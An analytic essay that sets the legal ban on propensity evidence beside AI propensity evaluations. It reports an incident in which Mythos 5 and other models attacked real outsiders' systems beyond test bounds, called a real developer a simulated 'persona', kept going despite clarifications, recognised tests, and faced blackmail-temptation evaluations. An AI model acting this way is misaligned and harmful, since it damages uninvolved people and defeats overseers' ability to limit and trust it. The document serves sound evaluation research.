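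A defendant's record should be compared with those of innocent people who might have been on trial, many of whom will also have records because the police look first at people they know. Suppose that 60 per cent of guilty defendants and 40 per cent of innocent ones have a similar conviction. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and a juror who thought guilt 50 per cent likely should move to 60 per cent on hearing about the conviction. Pearson and colleagues found a rise of about that size. If only 10 per cent of innocent defendants had such a conviction, the juror should move to 86 per cent, and a ten-point rise would be far too small. Nobody can say that jurors generally overvalue records without knowing how often innocent defendants have them.

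Jurors also seem less swayed by an explicit prediction about reoffending than one might fear. *Justice at Risk?* (De Beuf, van Es and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 368 students in Belgium, 236 in the Netherlands and 75 Belgians eligible for jury service. All read about an assault with inconclusive evidence, and some also read an assessment that the defendant had a high or low risk of reoffending. The assessment had no direct effect on the proportion of guilty verdicts, though those told he was low-risk found his denial more believable. But a risk assessment is abstract, and jurors might react more strongly to descriptions of two dead women.

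### Stronger evidence or a lower standard of proof

Evidence of a defendant's other acts can raise convictions in two ways. It may persuade a juror that the defendant is more likely to be guilty, or it may make her willing to convict at a lower probability of guilt because she would regret a mistaken conviction less. Most studies count verdicts, which reflect both effects.

A simple model of the decision shows the difference. If a juror thinks convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, she should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90 per cent:

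required probability = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

Suppose a juror acquits because she thinks the probability of guilt is only 80 per cent. Evidence that the defendant drowned two other wives might raise her estimate to 95 per cent, and she would convict. Or it might leave her estimate at 80 per cent but make her think that wrongly convicting him would be only three times as bad as wrongly acquitting him. The probability required to convict would then be 75 per cent, so she would still convict. Eisenberg and Hans found evidence that criminal records mattered when the other evidence was weak, which fits either explanation.

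Cheung and Lagnado (2023), in *Defendant Character Influences Mock Juror Judgments of Blame, Guilt, and Punishment*, measured some of these reactions separately. They gave 143 people a transcript of a theft trial in stages. In one version, the defendant had been rude to an elderly woman and had convictions for domestic violence and disorderly conduct, all of which is little evidence of whether he steals. In another, he had helped the woman and had no record. People wanted to punish the first defendant more. Their estimates of guilt also differed, but the difference faded as they read more of the evidence, and the verdicts did not shift.

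So people can think badly of a defendant without becoming more likely to convict him. But the case was so strong that only 22 of the 143 acquitted, which made a lower standard of proof hard to detect.

A better experiment would use cases ranging from very weak to very strong, and have jurors give both a verdict and a probability of guilt. If hearing about other acts only changes how likely jurors think guilt is, those who put the probability at 80 per cent should convict equally often whether or not they have heard about the other acts. If they convict more often after hearing about them, they are demanding less proof. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (2007), a mock-jury study of DNA evidence, introduced a method for inferring what probability of guilt is enough for most jurors to convict. Jurors might adjust the probability they report to justify their verdict, so a researcher could ask one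 group for verdicts and another for probabilities, then compare the groups case by case.

The researcher could test the doctrine itself by describing a wife's death in the bath and varying how many of the husband's other wives had drowned, how many had lived, and how common such accidents were. The researcher would give some jurors no special instruction, tell some to consider only coincidence, and allow others to reason from propensity. Jurors who were thinking about coincidence should respond to how common accidents are and how many wives had survived. The researcher could tell another group that the husband had admitted murdering the other wives who drowned. There would then be no coincidence to weigh, so if jurors with the coincidence instruction became still more likely to convict, they would be relying on his disposition.

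Even a successful instruction might not do what Imwinkelried wants. If the other deaths made jurors more willing to convict the husband of the murder charged, they would probably have connected the deaths by supposing he was a man who killed his wives. But if the instruction stopped them from lowering the standard of proof, it would still protect him from one of the harms the ban is meant to prevent.

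## Why evaluators of AI systems look for propensity

People who test AI systems can repeat much the same situation many times to see how often a system acts in a given way, whereas no one could repeat Smith's marriage to Mundy to see how often she drowned. Testers usually want to find out the system's propensity, which is what the ban on character evidence keeps from a jury.

A propensity evaluation tests what an AI system tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, a language model, a program that generates text and can use it to operate other software, may be able to break into a computer, and a propensity evaluation would test whether it does so without permission. A jury reasoning from propensity must still infer the charged event from the defendant's disposition, but an evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release does not need to infer a particular event, because the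 decision depends on what the model will do in many later situations. Even in court, the ban on propensity reasoning does not apply when disposition is itself in dispute.

So evaluators have no reason to present propensity reasoning as something else, but they still have to do it well.

### Measuring a tendency

Tests of ability usually assume that more is better. Exam designers often use item response theory, in which the probability of a correct answer is

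P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that this formula does not suit propensities, because a system can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. Suppose a system has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so an over-cautious system that takes the $10 and a reckless one that takes the chance of $500 both choose badly.

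They therefore give each question a band of suitable propensity, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two S-shaped curves:

P(correct) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the propensity. The factor A raises the probability to 1 in the middle of the band, and the probability falls to about a half at either limit. The measured propensity is the value of θ that makes the system's actual pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

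Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on twelve language models and four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each propensity and had another model assign the bands. They tested the models without any instruction and with instructions to lean one way or the other, in steps from −3 to +3. In most cases the correlation between the instruction and the measured propensity was at least 0.9. But one model hardly responded to instructions about introversion (a correlation of 0.12), and another, Llama 3.2, was strongly inclined to take risks without any instruction.

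They also tried to predict which questions a model would get right. Knowing which propensities and abilities a question required, rather than the abilities alone, improved the predictions slightly, from about 0.68 to 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On six existing tests not designed to measure propensity, the gain was about 0.02 when the predictor had not seen the test and close to zero otherwise. These results show that evaluators can measure some tendencies on a scale, and that this helps a little with unfamiliar tasks. The results are weaker evidence about what a model will do many hours into a difficult job, when it is choosing its own actions rather than picking one of three answers.

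### Running the same situation again

Evaluators can save a situation and rerun it hundreds of times. They can change one feature and keep everything else the same. They can also measure how often a system makes an innocent mistake, a rate that Imwinkelried would have judges take from common experience or an epidemiologist.

Suppose that a model working on a long task deletes a stranger's files after describing them in its written reasoning as test data. Evaluators restore the situation just before the deletion and let the model continue 200 times. It deletes the files in 14 of the reruns, or 7 per cent, so the true rate is probably between about 4 and 11 per cent. The original deletion was therefore not a fluke, but the evaluators still do not know why it happened.

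They then add a clear record of who owns the files and rerun the test 300 times, and the model deletes nothing. If the deletion rate were still 7 per cent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 3 billion, and even at 4 per cent it would be about 1 in 200,000. So the record made the difference, and the natural explanation is that the model had been mistaken about who owned the files. If the model had kept deleting files at the same rate, a mistake about ownership would have been a poor explanation.

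The record might have worked in some other way, perhaps by making the model more cautious in general or by revealing that this was a test. The evaluators could check by adding an equally prominent record about something irrelevant. They also cannot conclude that the rate is now zero, because no deletions in 300 reruns is compatible with any rate up to about 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, they would see no deletions about 74 per cent of the time, yet there would be about 1,000 deletions if the situation arose a million times. All 500 reruns began from the same situation, so more reruns would reduce the uncertainty about that situation only.

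### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, carried out this kind of investigation after an incident in its own cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid 2026) reports that Mythos 5 and another company's model took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs over four days of testing.

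In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the developer a "persona", as if the developer were a character in the exercise. Its conduct therefore had a possible innocent explanation, just as Smith's wives might have drowned by accident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) set out to test that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

A model on a long task periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before a key step and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. They let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, 25 times for each number of clarifications they tried. Separately, they asked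 the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

If the conduct had depended on the mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm. With all 16, it still went ahead with the attack in all 25 reruns, so the true rate was probably above 89 per cent. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 per cent, but the drop is clear.

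So Mythos 5 tended to carry on with whatever seemed to serve its task, despite strong evidence that a real person would suffer, unless something expressly ruled it out. This was not a tendency to attack regardless of what anyone told it.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the developer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than the other models tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes favour the opposite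 conclusion. This last point is a little weaker because the investigators knew that the developer was real and may have been slower to notice bad arguments that the developer was real.

The method is also awkward because the developer in the reruns was simulated, so a model that suspected this was right. The investigators left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this part of the study because it suspected a simulation so often. Such suspicion is a less likely explanation of Mythos 5's conduct, since when asked directly, with enough clarifications, it said that a real person would be harmed.

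One incident might still have depended on its particular situation, so the investigators also wrote 100 different simulated security exercises, each with a stated target, and counted how often models took the final step of a serious attack on an outsider.

| Model | Runs reaching the final step | Main reason given for not reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
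| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 may have different dispositions even though they have the same score. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not find a way to succeed, and a more capable model with the same disposition might have continued.

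The figure for Mythos 5 comes from five runs of each of 100 scenarios. If all 500 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 4 percentage points. If the scenario entirely determined what the model did, the repeats would add nothing and the margin would be about 10 points. Either way, the figure is far above those for the later Anthropic models. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2 per cent of runs. The investigators therefore could not say how much of the improvement came from a better disposition and how much from better recognition of tests.

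### Anthropic's two readings of its own incidents

Anthropic had found similar incidents in its own records, and interpreted them before doing any experiments. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published at the end of July, reported that models had entered the real systems of three organisations. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test). On this reading, the models attacked real targets because they believed, arguably with good reason, that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

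In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models had said. It instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

One of the experiments behind this change came close to measuring the rate of innocent error. Anthropic took the pieces of evidence that Mythos 5 had encountered during its incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, which had no task to finish. The copies took 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly took what it saw as real in about 1 per cent of its steps, and took it as part of a simulation in 72 per cent. Honest misreading by a model of this ability can explain some of those errors, but not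 nearly that many.

Changing one feature at a time also showed that different models had made different mistakes. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 acknowledged this at one key point from 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still took the disputed actions just as often. An older model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. It acted against the target in about 69 per cent of reruns, and in 67 per cent when Anthropic added further proof that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's conduct did depend on a mistaken belief about permission, but Anthropic still considered it reckless not to have checked.

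A single good act proved as poor a guide to one model's disposition as a single bad one. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that its newest model, which had behaved best, stopped of its own accord after recognising a real company, though it warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

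The two investigations seem to have produced conflicting results about Mythos 5. In Anthropic's reruns, one unmistakable line stating that the target was on the public internet stopped the original attack every time, although in 22 per cent of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In the Institute's reruns, none of the 16 clarifications stopped the model. This is probably because Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had received, while the Institute put its clarifications in a long summary of earlier work. Anthropic found a similar effect with reminders about which systems were in bounds. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40 per cent when it was three steps back.

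The July reading was partly right. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed, so the configuration error was one cause. The models' disposition was another. A configuration error also cannot explain the Institute's incident, because the Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

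### Which reasons for the ban still apply

The danger that jurors will punish someone for being a bad person barely applies to evaluations of AI systems. Evaluators look for harmful tendencies so that developers can change them. A developer that finds one can retrain the model, restrict it or decide not to release it.

The presumption of innocence doesn't matter much either, because nobody is on trial and the harms from error are different. If a developer thinks releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, the reasoning that required a juror to be 90 per cent sure of guilt implies that the developer should hold back any model with more than a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, so evidence far too weak for a conviction could justify a delay.

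Evaluators need to test models by surprise, even though surprise is unfair to an accused person. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which is why the Institute could not fully interpret the newer models' good results.

Evaluators can easily rerun a situation, but they still face a version of the trial within a trial, because someone has to decide what happened in each rerun. With thousands of transcripts, they usually use another model to do this. Anthropic could not check all of the grades by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between two versions of a situation than in any single rate, since a grader's errors should affect both versions in much the same way. In the example of the deleted files, the grader reported no deletions in 300 reruns, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 1 per cent, and no more than about two of the 14 deletions it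 reported in the first set are likely to be false alarms.

The danger of overvaluing the evidence remains, and may be greater than in court because the results come as precise percentages. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote their 100 scenarios to resemble an incident that had already happened. The 60 per cent is the rate in situations chosen to bring out this conduct, and estimating the rate in ordinary use requires knowing how often such situations arise. If they arose once in every 100,000 tasks, we would expect 6 attacks per million. Nobody knows the real frequency, and it can't be worked out from published incidents because, as Lemieux and Abouzeid note, these include only what companies noticed and chose to disclose. The same difficulty arises when a prosecutor lists the wives who drowned without saying how many marriages there were.

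A tendency may also fail to carry over from one kind of situation to another. Some evidence suggests that models have something like a general character. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and found that models that did well in one category, such as honesty, tended to do well in others, such as accepting correction. But these results are averages over many scenarios, which predict other averages much better than they predict a single act, as with the schoolchildren Hartshorne and May tested. Petrova and Burden also say that benchmark scores do not reliably predict what models do in use.

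Training can make a test score less informative by improving it without improving much else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that tempts a model to do something unethical, such as blackmail, to achieve its goal. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in very similar situations lowered its rate of misconduct on the test from 22 to 15 per cent. Rewriting the examples to include ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3 per cent. Yet training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misconduct on separate audits. After such training, a low rate of misconduct on the test is mainly evidence about that test. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, improved the test score as much and carried over better to the audits.

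In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models does its research partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of the July incidents. None of those tests had combined a security exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

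The remedy is to vary the scenarios widely and keep some of them out of training. Excluding the evidence would make no sense, because propensity is what the evaluator is trying to measure.

### Explaining a single incident

Once somebody asks why a particular incident happened, the evaluator is in much the same position as a jury.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to inferring from a bad outcome that a system was misaligned, meaning that it departed from what people intended. A well-behaved system can cause harm by accident, and bad conduct can do little or no damage, as in the July incident, where the developer refused the harmful change. Intentions are also easy to reconstruct afterwards, when almost any harm can be called unintended. Großmann compares this to hindsight in negligence cases, where courts are supposed to judge an action by what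 someone could have known at the time. He wants evaluators to set the standard in advance and judge the system against it.

Reruns partly answer this objection because they measure what the model does, not whether harm follows. The Institute also specified in advance which target was permitted in its 100 scenarios. But in Anthropic's incidents, the instructions had not specified which systems were permitted, so someone could fairly ask what standard the models had violated. Anthropic would presumably answer that a model should leave strangers' computers alone without being told to.

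Reruns of an incident are better evidence about it than the deaths of Burnham and Lofty were about Mundy's. They start from the situation in dispute, with everything the model had read and done up to that point, so nobody has to argue that the circumstances were similar. But they show what the model would have done, which doesn't always explain why it acted as it did, just as a husband who is willing to drown his wife may still lose her to an accident. The Institute's reruns show that Mythos 5 would very probably have gone ahead even without its mistake about the developer, but the mistake may still have contributed to what it did in July.

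To settle that, investigators need evidence of what was going on at the time. Lindsey writes that such investigations often "hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted". Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. The tools detected a sign that Mythos 5 was treating its surroundings as real in 44 of the 234 steps where it had described them as simulated. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from the occasion itself and does not depend on any tendency. But it is weak because the tools' descriptions are sometimes made up, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive.

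Evaluators may also not know which system caused the harm. Suppose one of two AI agents damaged a database and the logs have been lost. In tests, agent A causes this kind of damage in 0.6 per cent of sessions and agent B in 0.01 per cent. If each had one session with the database, the odds are about 60 to 1 that A did it. If B had 100 times as many sessions as A, the odds are about 60 to 100, so B is more likely to have done it even though it causes such damage far less often per session. Blaming A because of its test results alone would be the same error that courts fear jurors will make when they hear about a defendant's criminal record.

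### Liability and other similar incidents

If the database's owner sued, the defendant would be a company or a person, because a court cannot currently order a model to pay damages. Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish the duty to prevent the next incident, which developers, testers and operators can share, from blame or legal liability for the last one. Test results can guide prevention immediately, but in a lawsuit the rules of evidence would determine what a jury could hear about them.

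Rule 404(b) bars evidence of other acts offered to prove "a person's character" but does not define "person". The general definition in federal statutes covers companies as well as individuals but does not mention machines, and nothing else in Rule 404 suggests that it covers software. On the ordinary reading, the owner could offer A's test results to show that A probably caused the damage. The judge would still have to consider whether the results were relevant, whether the testing methods were reliable, and whether Rule 403 required excluding the results. But the rule would bar evidence that A's developer had been careless with other products if it were offered to show that the developer had been careless with this one, because the developer is a person and the rule applies in civil cases too.

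Courts have long experience of this with ordinary products. Someone injured by a machine may usually prove that other machines of the same design have injured other people, as long as those accidents happened in substantially similar circumstances. The required degree of similarity depends on what the accidents are meant to prove. In *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), a helicopter engine case, a federal appeals court required a high degree of similarity for evidence that a product was dangerous, and less for evidence that the manufacturer had notice of the danger. If enough people had used the product in similar conditions, some courts also let a manufacturer prove that there were no earlier accidents, which is the counterpart of finding no deletions in 300 reruns.

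Courts don't bar evidence of an engine's tendencies, because nobody thinks a jury will punish an engine for its past. They still require earlier accidents to be similar to the one at issue, because jurors may give too much weight to accidents that had a different cause. The argument from repeated accidents depends on a shared cause, which a shared design can supply only if the same part of the design was at fault each time.

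Applying this to AI systems would raise the question of what counts as the same product. Mythos 5 took the final step of an attack in 60 per cent of the Institute's runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 per cent, so incidents involving one may prove very little about the other. The Institute also ran the tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds to the models it sells, and a defendant would argue that this made the circumstances different.

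In a negligence claim, it also matters when the rate was measured. The 60 per cent rate might help to show that Mythos 5 was already dangerous when Anthropic released it in June 2026, but nobody had measured it by then. The owner would have to show either that Anthropic knew of the danger from other evidence or that a careful developer would have run such a test before release.
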